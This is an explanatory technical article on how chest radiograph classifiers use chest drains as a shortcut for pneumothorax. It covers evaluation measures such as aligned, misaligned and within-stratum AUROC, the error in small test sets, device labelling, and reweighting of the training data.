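# Training methods to reduce support-device shortcuts in chest radiograph models

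## How a chest drain becomes a shortcut

A chest radiograph is an X-ray image of the chest. Large public collections of these images began to appear in 2017, and researchers have since used them to train neural networks to detect disease. Each training image has a label for the presence or absence of a disease, and training adjusts the network until its scores agree with the labels. This procedure does not restrict the network to the signs a radiologist would look for. To predict the label, the network can just as well use a feature that is associated with the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

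Radiographs of hospital patients often show support devices, such as tubes, lines, drains and pacemakers, that a network can use as shortcuts. The best-studied case is the chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A network can detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and so score well on a test made up mostly of treated patients but miss patients who have not yet been treated. Several training methods aim to prevent this by changing the mix of images, the quantity that training minimises, or the information about devices that the network retains.

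### Pneumothorax and its treatment

A pneumothorax is air in the pleural space, between the lung and the chest wall. According to Jain, Kandula and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous Pneumothorax*, cases range from chance findings to life-threatening collapse of the circulation. In an upright patient, the main sign on a radiograph is the edge of the lung, which Khan, Al-Jahdali and colleagues (2009), in *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*, describe as a thin white line with no lung markings beyond it. This pleural line can be hard to find. *Occult pneumothorax, revisited* explains that when the patient lies flat, as many intensive-care patients do, the air collects at the front and base of the chest, and the line rarely shows unless the pneumothorax is sizable. Skin folds, catheters and the patient's gown can also produce similar lines.

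A chest drain (also called a chest tube or thoracostomy tube) runs through the chest wall into the pleural space and lets the air out. It contains a radiopaque line, which blocks X-rays and so stands out on the image, helping staff check the tube's position.

People without medical training can learn to spot a chest drain. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two of the researchers studied guidelines and then looked for drains on 3,709 images labelled as pneumothorax. Both were certain about nearly all of the images, and the team concluded that marking tubes is easier than marking disease. Drains can also reveal the diagnosis to experts. The pig experiment in *The intrapleural volume threshold for ultrasound detection of pneumothoraces* used drains that X-rays pass through, so that the radiologist reading the images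 could not infer the diagnosis from them.

Chest drains are only loosely linked to pneumothorax, and the link depends on local practice. Doctors also use drains to remove fluid from the pleural space, so some patients with a drain never had a pneumothorax, and many patients with a pneumothorax never get a drain. The nursing study *Pneumothorax* reports that 73.3% of pneumothorax patients at one regional centre had chest drainage. A trial protocol, *Conservative management versus invasive management of significant traumatic pneumothoraces*, gives a figure of around half for patients admitted with a pneumothorax caused by injury. Practice also changes over time. *Trends in incidence of pneumothorax in England* describes newer British guidance that goes by symptoms rather than size for patients without known lung disease, and encourages treatment without a hospital stay. A network that has learned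 how often one hospital drains its patients may therefore make errors at hospitals where the rate is different.

### What standard training rewards

A network for this task has two parts. The encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, its features, and the classification head, usually the last layer or layers, turns those features into a score between 0 and 1. Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, for example, took a network built for everyday photographs and replaced its last layer with one that had an output for each chest label. For a single disease, with a label y of 1 or 0 and a score f, the loss they used is

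−y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f).

The loss is close to zero when the score is confident and right, and grows without limit as a wrong score becomes more confident. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average of this loss over all training images. Every image counts equally in the average, whatever kind of patient it shows.

An invented training set of 1,000 images is enough to show what follows from this. Disease and device can each be present or absent, which gives four disease-device groups:

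| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| No pneumothorax | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

The 910 images with both pneumothorax and a drain, or with neither, are aligned, and the 90 with only one of the two are misaligned. Pneumothorax is present in 150 of the 190 images with a drain (79%) and in 50 of the 810 without one (6%).

If the network cannot get any information from the image, its best choice is to give every image a score of 0.20, the overall share with pneumothorax. Its average loss (with natural logarithms) is then 0.50. If it can detect only the drain, it scores images with a drain at 0.79 and the others at 0.06, and the average loss drops to 0.29. Detecting the drain therefore removes 43% of the loss without using any information about the lungs.

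Learning to detect the pleural line could still lower the network's loss. About 70% of the remaining loss comes from the 90 misaligned images, which the network would score correctly if it could detect the disease itself. But only 50 images in the set show a pneumothorax without a drain, and the pleural line in them is faint. A large network can also lower its loss on these 50 images by memorising them, which doesn't help it detect pneumothorax in new patients.

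Even a network that reads the pleural line fairly well can lower its average loss by also using the drain when the line is unclear. In the example, 75% of images with pneumothorax show a drain, against 5% of images without, so the presence of a drain multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by 15 and its absence divides them by almost 4. A better optimiser would not fix this, because the average loss is lowest when the network uses the shortcut. The shortcut lowers the score of an untreated patient with a small pneumothorax, because the image shows no drain.

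The usual performance measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), hides the problem well. It is the probability that a random diseased image scores higher than a random disease-free one, with ties counting as half, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Among all pairs of one diseased and one disease-free image in the invented set, only the diseased image has a drain in 71%, only the disease-free image has one in about 1%, and the rest tie. The network that detects only drains therefore has an AUROC of 0.85. If it calls pneumothorax whenever it finds a drain, its accuracy is 91%, even though it gets every misaligned image wrong. The next section covers measures built on those images.

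Real drains seem easy for networks to learn. Cheplygina and colleagues trained a drain detector on part of their roughly 3,500 annotated images, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on held-out drain labels from a radiologist. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained on 4,000 images from another hospital and got an AUROC of only 0.70 for pneumothorax when the test images had no drains. The gap is wide, although the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different data and network designs.

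### The first measurements

Three public datasets supply most of the images in this line of research. NIH ChestX-ray14, which extends the dataset in *ChestX-ray8* (2017), has 112,120 frontal radiographs with 14 disease labels that software extracted from radiology reports. Just under 5% of the images have the pneumothorax label. CheXpert, from Stanford, has about 224,000 images from 65,240 patients, also with labels from reports. Of the three, only SIIM-ACR Pneumothorax includes a radiologist's pixel-level outline of each pneumothorax, as *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes.

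In 2017, within months of ChestX-ray14's release, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner pointed out that many of its "pneumothorax" images showed patients who already had a drain. Baltruschat and colleagues followed up with heatmaps of the image regions that contributed most to a network's score. The hottest region was over the pneumothorax in one test image and over the drain in another. This showed that the shortcut could occur, but two images are too few to estimate how often it does.

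The first numbers came from Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of an existing network that reproduced a well-known ChestX-ray14 result, and found that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set had a drain, and 80% did. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The team also grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's features, without using the drain labels. Drains were present in 17% of images in the group with many errors and 84% in the group with few.

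The 0.77 is the figure that matters for patients, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. A drain usually means that somebody has already found and treated the pneumothorax, so software that flags it adds little.

It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from the shortcut, because the labels are less accurate for images without drains. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) reprints a check of 50 ChestX-ray14 images labelled as pneumothorax. The label was correct for 90% of all 50 images, but for only 60% of those without a drain. If 40% of the images labelled as diseased are disease-free, even a perfect detector can only rank them at chance against the other disease-free images, so its AUROC would be about 0.80. An AUROC of 0.77 would then be close to the best the labels allow. However, the 60% figure is probably based on only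 about ten images, so it is weak evidence.

The 0.94 is harder to explain without the shortcut. In the same check, many of the images with drains showed no other sign of pneumothorax, most likely because treatment had re-expanded the lung. These images contain little besides the tube that could lead a network to rank them near the top.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the measurement with different training data. They trained on up to 24,000 CheXpert images, half of them with pneumothorax, and drew the training set three times to see how much the results varied. Each test had 300 diseased and 300 disease-free images, and only the share of diseased images with drains changed. With the largest training set, AUROC was 0.77 when none of the diseased images had drains, 0.81 when half did and 0.85 when all did. On ChestX-ray14 images, from a hospital the networks had not seen in training,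 the figures were 0.66, 0.74 and 0.81, so the gap between all and none roughly doubled. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images narrowed the gap on CheXpert only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08.

None of the disease-free images in these tests had a drain, so a network that detected only drains would have scored 0.75, 1.0 and 0.5. The real networks' scores were far from these. They had evidently learned a good deal about pneumothorax, with some help from the drain. But without drains in the disease-free images, the tests could not reveal false alarms on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax.

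*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later partly filled this gap by showing that a network's confidence in pneumothorax was consistently higher on images with drains, including images labelled as free of pneumothorax. This is more direct evidence than a difference in AUROC, because larger pneumothoraces or incorrect labels on the untreated cases would not readily produce it.

A newer result looks milder but is compatible with heavy use of the shortcut. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested the image encoder of MedCLIP, a model that learned from both radiographs and reports. They found an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But they also split the disease-free images by drain, so each comparison was between two images with a drain or two without, and the drain could not help the ranking. The drain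 labels on the disease-free images were also poor. A program had marked 46% of those test images as showing a drain, and when the researchers checked five images themselves, they found drains it had missed in three.

Some networks do no worse on images without drains. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) found this for a commercial product trained on 124 findings, including drains.

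Nearly all the evidence on specific devices concerns drains, partly because drains are the devices researchers have labeled. The same reasoning would apply to any device that goes with a disease and is easier to see than the disease. A model could use a pacemaker as a sign of heart disease, or breathing tubes and central venous lines as signs of the conditions that bring people to intensive care.

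## What the trained model should do, and how to measure it

A training method that removes a shortcut often makes a model score lower on an ordinary test, because the shortcut also works on the test images. Before comparing methods, we therefore need to decide what the improved model should do differently and how to measure that.

### Two goals

One goal is that the presence of a drain should not affect the model's score. If two patients have equally visible pneumothoraces and only one has a drain, they should get the same score. The same applies to two patients without a pneumothorax. Among patients with the same disease status, then, the presence of a drain should not help predict the score. Fairness researchers call this condition equalized odds and usually apply it to traits such as sex or race.

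The other goal is a model that detects pneumothorax well in patients without a drain, regardless of how it performs in other patients. Patients without a drain would benefit most from detection. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician asked an AI coding agent for a pneumothorax model that depends less on drains. In its guidance for users, the agent recommended the model for emergency triage and for checks after procedures, before anyone inserts a drain. It also warned that nobody has validated the model for patients who already have a drain. In that group, the model detected only 55% of pneumothoraces.

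The goals differ because a drain is real evidence of pneumothorax, as the invented training set in the previous section showed. A score that ignores the drain discards this evidence. The practical reasons to ignore it are that staff already know who has a drain and that the link between drain and disease varies between hospitals.

A model can find the disease well and still depend on drains. For example, if it adds the same amount to the score of every image with a drain, it still ranks patients without drains correctly among themselves. But when patients with and without drains share a worklist, the added amount moves treated patients ahead of untreated ones. A model that assigns random scores doesn't depend on drains at all, but it is useless. Evidence that a model depends less on drains therefore needs to be accompanied by evidence that it can still find the disease.

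### The missing fourth group

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) chose the second goal for the NIH ChestX-ray14 images, largely because of the labels they had. The radiologist who labelled drains for Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had looked only at images with pneumothorax. That left three groups in the validation data: 10,714 disease-free images, 204 with pneumothorax but no drain, and 300 with both. As far as the team knew, the dataset had no disease-free images with drains, so using the drain would not necessarily hurt any group, and they did not try to make the model ignore it. They computed separate AUROCs for pneumothorax with and without drains, both against the same disease-free images, and reported the lower one.

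A three-group test of this kind cannot detect false alarms on patients with drains, because every image with a drain label also shows a pneumothorax. If a model gives all of these images a high score, every score counts as correct. The tests by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had the same limitation.

The NIH images almost certainly include patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, but their drains are not labelled. The later annotations by Cheplygina and colleagues also cover only images with pneumothorax. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, therefore trained a drain detector on those annotations and ran it on the disease-free images. Pedersen and colleagues reused the resulting labels, which mark drains on 46% of the disease-free test images. Zhao and colleagues trained their own detector on the same annotations. They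 write that 16% of false alarms would fall on images with drains if drains played no role, so their detector presumably marked drains on 16% of the disease-free images. The two detectors' results thus seem to differ by a factor of almost three on the same test set. Neither detector was trained on disease-free images, and the 100% sensitivity that Zhao and colleagues report for theirs was measured on images with pneumothorax.

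The "disease-free" group in three-group tests on NIH data therefore contains an unknown number of patients with drains. If a model gives higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains, these patients lower its AUROC for untreated pneumothorax by an unknown amount.

Reliance on chest drains is easier to detect with a test set that includes images with and without pneumothorax, each with and without a drain. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) used 3,062 radiographs of patients lying flat at a Munich hospital. Of the 2,302 images without pneumothorax, 293 showed a chest drain. One prototype had an AUROC of 0.77 for one-sided pneumothorax with a drain and 0.60 for one-sided pneumothorax without, both against all disease-free images. It did no better than chance at distinguishing pneumothorax without a drain from disease-free images with one,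 whatever the size of the pneumothorax. Its AUROC reached 0.86 for pneumothorax with a drain against disease-free images without one. Size is unlikely to explain the gap, since about 40% of the one-sided pneumothoraces measured less than 1 cm both with and without drains.

### Measures for the four groups

AUROC compares pairs of one diseased and one disease-free image, so each way of choosing the pairs gives a different measure:

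| Measure | Diseased images | Disease-free images |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AUROC | with drain | without drain |
| Misaligned AUROC | without drain | with drain |
| Within-stratum AUROC, drain | with drain | with drain |
| Within-stratum AUROC, no drain | without drain | without drain |

The ordinary AUROC is the average of these four, weighted by how common each kind of pair is. In the invented set, 71% of pairs are aligned, 1% are misaligned, 4% have two drains and 24% have none. Even if the model ranked every misaligned pair in the wrong order, the ordinary AUROC would barely change.

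Other papers use different names for these measures. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, used them to test whether software that flags abusive comments was reacting to words such as "gay". They call within-stratum AUROC "subgroup AUC" and describe misaligned AUROC as the AUC of background positives against subgroup negatives. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) defines a general version, xAUC, which compares positive cases from one group with negative cases from another. For chest radiographs, Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, report a "robust AUROC" of 0.46 for a model with standard training.

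Two other measures summarise the groups in one number. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest share of correct decisions in any disease-device group at a chosen threshold. The harmonic mean of aligned AUROC A and misaligned AUROC M is 2AM/(A + M), which lies closer to the smaller of the two. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, use it to tune and compare methods. They prefer it to the arithmetic mean because it penalises improving one AUROC at the other's expense, and to worst-group performance because it uses all the data.

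### A toy model

A simple model shows how these measures behave. Let each image's score be

score = x + b (if a drain is present),

where x is the evidence for disease that the network extracts from the lungs, and b is a fixed bonus for a drain. Assume that x is normally distributed with variance 1, and that its mean is 0 in disease-free images and 1 in diseased ones, with or without a drain.

The score of a random diseased image minus that of a random disease-free image is then normal with variance 2. Its mean is 1 if both images have a drain or neither does, 1 + b for an aligned pair, and 1 − b for a misaligned pair. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(mean/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

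The table gives the results for several values of b. Worst-group accuracy is for a threshold of (1 + b)/2, which for positive b is halfway between the highest and lowest group means. The last column is the ordinary AUROC for the mix of patients in the invented training set.

| b | Aligned AUROC | Misaligned AUROC | Within-stratum AUROC | Harmonic mean | Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
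| −1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 50% | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 50% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 31% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 7% | 0.92 |

Standard training on the invented set would favour the bottom row, because the average loss is lowest when b equals the logarithm of the odds ratio between drain and disease. That odds ratio is (150 × 760)/(50 × 40) = 57, which gives b ≈ 4. Removing the bonus would lower the ordinary AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76, even though the network would detect disease from the lungs just as well. A drop in ordinary AUROC therefore does not prove that a method has damaged the model.

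Within-stratum AUROC is 0.76 in every row. It measures how well the model finds the disease, and a constant bonus cannot affect it because either both images in a pair get the bonus or neither does. If the goal is to serve patients without drains, the no-drain version is the natural measure, but it doesn't show whether the score ignores the drain. The lower of the two AUROCs in a three-group test has the same limitation, because it is 0.76 whether b is 0, 2 or 4 if the disease-free images really have no drains.

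The hidden bonus affects results again when one fixed threshold is used for all patients. With b = 2 and the invented mix of patients, a threshold that detects 90% of all pneumothoraces detects 99% of those in patients with a drain but only 63% of those in patients without one. It also raises a false alarm for 91% of disease-free patients with drains and 25% of those without. A hospital that only wants to screen patients without drains could avoid the low detection rate by setting the threshold on those patients alone.

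Misaligned AUROC responds so strongly to the bonus that it can be misleading as a sign of progress. Reducing b from 2 to 0 raises it from 0.24 to 0.76 with no improvement in detecting disease. Kina and Petersen obtained a similar increase on CheXpert images, from 0.23 to 0.73, by adjusting a finished model's scores separately for images with and without drains. Such adjustments cannot change the ranking within either group as long as they preserve the order of the scores, as calibration curves normally do. The model became less dependent on the drain but no better at telling a collapsed lung from a healthy one.

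When misaligned AUROC exceeds aligned AUROC, the model has probably been overcorrected, so that a drain now lowers its score. One model in the same study, built on the frozen encoder MedSigLIP, had an aligned AUROC of 0.89 and a misaligned AUROC of 0.57 after standard training. With both a training penalty and a score adjustment, aligned AUROC fell to 0.58 and misaligned AUROC rose to 0.91. In the toy model fitted to these numbers, a drain adds about 0.8 to the score before the correction and subtracts about 0.8 after it, while the disease evidence stays nearly the same. The harmonic mean is a poor way to detect this reversal because it moves only from 0.69 to 0.71, and in the toy table it is identical for b = 1 and b = −1.

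Worst-group accuracy also doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a poorly chosen threshold. In the toy model with b = 2 it is 31%, but a model with no bonus also scores 31% if its threshold is 1.5 instead of 0.5, because it then misses most pneumothoraces of both kinds. An improvement may therefore come from a better threshold alone. Readers can easily check this if a study reports all four accuracies rather than only the lowest.

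Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap, a measure that isolates the bonus. Applied to drains, it is the probability that a random diseased image with a drain scores higher than a random diseased image without one, minus one half. A second version does the same for disease-free images. Both are zero when the drain has no effect. In the toy model with b = 2, both are 0.42 regardless of how good the disease evidence is. One of their simulations shifts one group's scores upwards, but not enough to rank many negatives above positives. All the AUROCs stayed at 0.99 or above, while the gap was 0.42.

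### When images with drains differ in other ways

In the toy model, pneumothorax is equally visible with and without a drain. In practice it may not be, and the measures can then differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Sourget and colleagues tested six models trained on images and reports. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on a precision-based measure for images with drains, and the team took this as a sign of shortcut use. They also had drain labels for the disease-free images, so this appears to be a within-stratum comparison, in which a constant bonus for drains would not produce a gap. The gap could come from larger pneumothoraces or more accurate disease labels among the treated patients, or from a network that responds to the lungs differently when a drain is present.

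Comparing pneumothoraces of similar size rules out one of these explanations. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) looked only at small ones. Most models classified them well when the image contained a chest tube. Without a tube, every model performed at chance when the researchers trained only a simple classifier on its existing features. The models' outlines of the pneumothorax were poor with or without a tube. If the cases with a tube had been easier to see, their outlines should have been better too.

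The same problem can make a sound model look overcorrected. The final model of Zhao and colleagues detected 68% of pneumothoraces without drains but only 55% of those with drains. This gap is more likely to exist because many treated lungs had re-expanded and left little to detect than because the model had learned to treat drains as a sign of health. Images with drains accounted for 19% of its false alarms, and a penalty for drains would have pushed this figure below the 16% expected if drains played no role. The figure was 40% before the correction, so the model's dependence on drains clearly fell, provided that the detector's labels are roughly right.

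Errors in the drain labels can also make the shortcut look weaker than it is. In the toy model with b = 2, if one in five test images in the group "disease-free with drain" actually had no drain, the misaligned AUROC would be 0.34 instead of 0.24. Cheplygina and colleagues consider non-expert labels useful for training but say that one should never use them to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

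### How much a small test can show

Misaligned images are scarce, so balanced test sets tend to be small. Kina and Petersen tested on 100 images per dataset, 25 from each disease-device group. Even with perfect labels, results from so few images are imprecise.

For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. If a model gets 14 of 25 images in a group right, its measured accuracy is 56%, but its true accuracy in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 75%.

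For an AUROC of A measured on n diseased and n disease-free images, a common approximation to the squared standard error is

[A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²,

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). An AUROC of 0.73 from 25 images against 25 has a standard error of 0.07, and so a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.14. Kina and Petersen's rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is far too large to be chance. The difference between 0.73 and the 0.68 of a competing method in the same study is another matter, and a test of this size cannot settle which of the two is better.

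Worst-group accuracy is also biased downwards in small tests, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If a model's true accuracy is 70% in all four groups, its measured worst-group accuracy will average about 61% with 25 images per group.

In many papers, the "±" measures the spread over repeated training runs, not the uncertainty from sampling test images. Kina and Petersen trained each model ten times, and the misaligned AUROC of 0.23 had a standard deviation of 0.017 over the runs. The standard error from sampling 50 test images is about 0.067, four times as large. All ten models were tested on the same 50 images, so if these are unusually easy or hard, every run's AUROC shifts in the same direction. More runs would make the average more stable but would not bring it closer to the result for all patients.

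Larger groups are the only real remedy. Measuring an AUROC of 0.73 to within 0.05 takes about 200 images in each of the two groups, and measuring an accuracy of 56% to within 5 percentage points takes about 380. In the invented population, where 4% of patients have a drain but no pneumothorax, finding 200 such patients means checking about 5,000 images. The groups can differ in size because the AUROC for a given kind of pair does not depend on how common each group is. Rueckel and colleagues had 170 one-sided pneumothoraces without drains and 293 disease-free images with drains, enough to measure a misaligned AUROC near 0.5 to within about 0.05.

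The difference between two models' results can be estimated more precisely than either result alone, because both models are tested on the same images and tend to do worse on the same ones. Zhao and colleagues used this fact in a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set from the original at random, with replacement, and computes the difference between the two models on each. They repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval. If some patients have several images, the bootstrap should sample patients instead of single images, because images of the same patient resemble each other.

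A convincing comparison of a model before and after training against the shortcut would contain the following:

- The intended use, including whether patients with drains will be among those the model scores.
- The number of patients in each of the four disease-device groups, and who labelled the disease and the drains. An expert should have checked the drain labels on disease-free images in particular.
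- Aligned, misaligned and both within-stratum AUROCs for the two models on the same images.
- Sensitivity and false-alarm rate with and without drains, at a threshold chosen on other data.
- A 95% interval for each before-and-after difference, from resampling patients, with the spread over training runs given separately.
- Results by size of pneumothorax, or at least for the small ones.

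## Labelling devices and balancing the training images

In the invented training set, the drain predicts pneumothorax because few images show one without the other. Balancing changes how much each combination of disease and device counts in training so that the drain no longer predicts the disease. It doesn't change the network or the loss for a single image. But the developer has to know which training images show a drain, and none of the three main public datasets came with drain labels.

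### Where device labels come from

Some researchers have labelled devices by hand. Saab, Hooper and colleagues released tube labels for 1,951 SIIM-ACR images in *spatial specificity*, the code repository for their 2022 paper. Unlike the drain labels for NIH ChestX-ray14, these cover images with and without pneumothorax. They were probably made for testing, since their number equals the paper's 951 validation images plus its 1,000 test images. If so, the 10,096 training images have no tube labels. Kina and Petersen reused the labels with a different split of the dataset, in which at most 1,851 of the 10,575 training and validation images can have a tube label.

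For the NIH images, the two non-experts on Cheplygina and colleagues' team rated each image on a five-point scale from "certainly no drain" to "certainly a drain". The team kept the 3,543 images on which both were certain, all labelled as pneumothorax. The same two people also labelled 1,011 images from PadChest, a Spanish dataset, for chest drains, breathing tubes through the mouth or neck, and feeding tubes through the nose. Their agreement with PadChest's own labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.91 for breathing tubes through the neck and 0.72 for chest drains, but only moderate for breathing tubes through the mouth and for feeding tubes. A classifier trained on PadChest and tested on the non-expert labels also did worst on feeding tubes, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.84 for drains, so good labels for drains don't guarantee good labels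 for other devices.

Radiology reports are another source of device labels. For *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), researchers worked with radiologists to list terms such as "chest tube" and "pigtail catheter", then searched for them in the reports of MIMIC-CXR, a large American dataset. This takes little effort, but a report may omit a tube that ward staff already know about, or mention one they have just removed.

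Hand labels and report labels rarely cover the whole training set, so developers often train a drain detector on them and use it to label the rest. *Beyond Distribution Shift* applied its detector to the NIH images and closely reproduced the performance gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found between pneumothoraces with and without drains.

### Detector errors collect in the rarest group

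A detector can be accurate overall and still label one of the four groups badly. Suppose that it finds 95% of drains and correctly clears 95% of images without one, regardless of disease. Applied to the invented set of 1,000 images, it gives these groups:

| Group according to the detector | Images | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 145 | 98% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 55 | 86% |
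| No pneumothorax, drain | 76 | 50% |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 724 | 99.7% |

The set has 40 disease-free images with a drain, and the detector flags 38 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 760 disease-free images without a drain, which adds another 38. As a result, half of the images meant to teach the network that a drain can occur without pneumothorax contain no drain.

Balancing with these labels still weakens the association between drains and pneumothorax, but doesn't remove it. If each of the detector's four groups gets the same total weight, real drains appear in 56% of the weighted pneumothorax images and 25% of the weighted disease-free ones. The odds ratio between drain and disease falls from 57 to about 4, whereas full balance would bring it to 1.

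For this purpose, a detector that misses some drains is better than one that raises false alarms. With 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the detector would flag only 40 disease-free images, and 81% of those flags would be correct. Zhao and colleagues instead set a low threshold of 0.05 for their NIH detector, to miss as few drains as possible. In an earlier version of their study, which used SIIM-ACR images, the detector had a specificity of 95.2% and flagged 10.2% of the disease-free training images. If its specificity was the same on those images, about 44% of the flags were wrong. It may have differed, because it was measured only on images labelled as pneumothorax.

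One remedy is to keep only the images on which the detector is confident. Kina and Petersen did this for CheXpert, using a drain detector trained on the labels of Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. Two data science students had made those labels, marking drains until they had 300 pneumothorax images with one. The detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, with a range of about 0.74 to 0.94 by the formula in the previous section. Kina and Petersen kept images with scores below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of validation scores and discarded the rest, probably around four fifths of the collection. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, found the device labels of BRAX, a Brazilian dataset, too noisy to use as they were. They dropped every image on which a device classifier was less than 85% confident,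 which cut the set from 19,309 images to 14,636.

Keeping only the images that the detector classifies confidently makes the labels cleaner but the images less typical. A detector is most confident about thick, high-contrast tubes and chests with no hardware at all. The images it discards are more likely to show thin or half-hidden drains, or monitoring wires that look like drains. A network trained on the rest may learn to ignore obvious drains but still react to faint ones, and a test set filtered the same way would not reveal this. The filter can also remove the images that matter most, which show a drain or a pneumothorax without the other. If the detector learned from data in which the two occur together, it may treat a collapsed lung as a sign of a drain, and so be less confident about these images.

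Checking the flagged images by eye avoids most of these problems and is practical because the rare group is small. In the invented set, removing all 38 false alarms would mean checking 76 images. In SIIM-ACR, a detector that flags 10% of disease-free images would produce fewer than 1,000 to check.

### Subsampling, oversampling and weighting

Subsampling keeps the smallest group whole and draws the same number of images at random from each of the others. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines the method formally. The smallest group in the invented set has 40 images, so 160 of the 1,000 remain, and the network does not train on 720 of the 760 ordinary disease-free images. The result also depends on which images are drawn.

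Oversampling repeats images from the smaller groups until all four groups are the same size as the largest. One pass through the data then has 3,040 images, and each disease-free image with a drain appears 19 times. This discards no images, but the network still trains on only 40 different examples from that group, and repetition makes them easier to memorise. A common variant fills each training batch with equal numbers of images from the four groups, which has the same effect on average.

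Weighting leaves the images alone and multiplies each one's loss by a weight w. To give four groups equal influence, the weight for a group of size n_g in a training set of size n is

w = n / (4 n_g).

This makes half of the weighted set pneumothorax, when the real share is 20%, and the network's scores rise accordingly. A score of 0.5 from such a network corresponds to a probability of about 0.2 in the original mix of patients. Another choice of weights breaks the link between drain and disease without changing how common either is:

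w = P(disease status) × P(drain status) / P(both together).

For pneumothorax with a drain, this is 0.20 × 0.19 / 0.15 = 0.25. The table gives both sets of weights, with each group's weighted size in brackets.

| Group | Images | Equal-group weight | Weight that keeps prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 150 | 1.67 (250) | 0.25 (38) |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 50 | 5.00 (250) | 3.24 (162) |
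| No pneumothorax, drain | 40 | 6.25 (250) | 3.80 (152) |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 760 | 0.33 (250) | 0.85 (648) |

With the weights in the last column, pneumothorax appears in 20% of images with a drain and 20% of images without one, so detecting the drain alone no longer lowers the loss.

Unequal weights make training noisier because a few images dominate the average. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², estimates how many equally weighted images would give an average of the same precision. It is about 300 for the equal-group weights and about 600 for the weights that keep prevalence. The weights that keep prevalence are therefore the better default when the aim is only to remove the link. Equal-group weights make more sense when the developer cares as much about accuracy in the rare groups as in the common ones.

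Weighting is less effective in large networks than this arithmetic suggests. Once a network has memorised an image, its loss on that image is close to zero, so multiplying that loss by 6.25 changes almost nothing. Stopping training early or restricting the network in other ways preserves more of the weighting's effect. Subsampling removes the large majority group from which the network could learn the shortcut, but it also leaves far fewer images from which to learn the disease.

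### What balancing leaves in place

Developers often balance only the disease classes, for instance by training on equal numbers of images with and without pneumothorax. This leaves the shortcut in place because it doesn't change the proportion of images in each class that have a drain. In the invented set, 75% of pneumothorax images still have a drain, against 5% of the others, so the odds ratio is still 57. The share of drain images that show pneumothorax rises from 79% to 94%. The CheXpert networks of Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues were trained on sets that were half pneumothorax, and still did better on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without.

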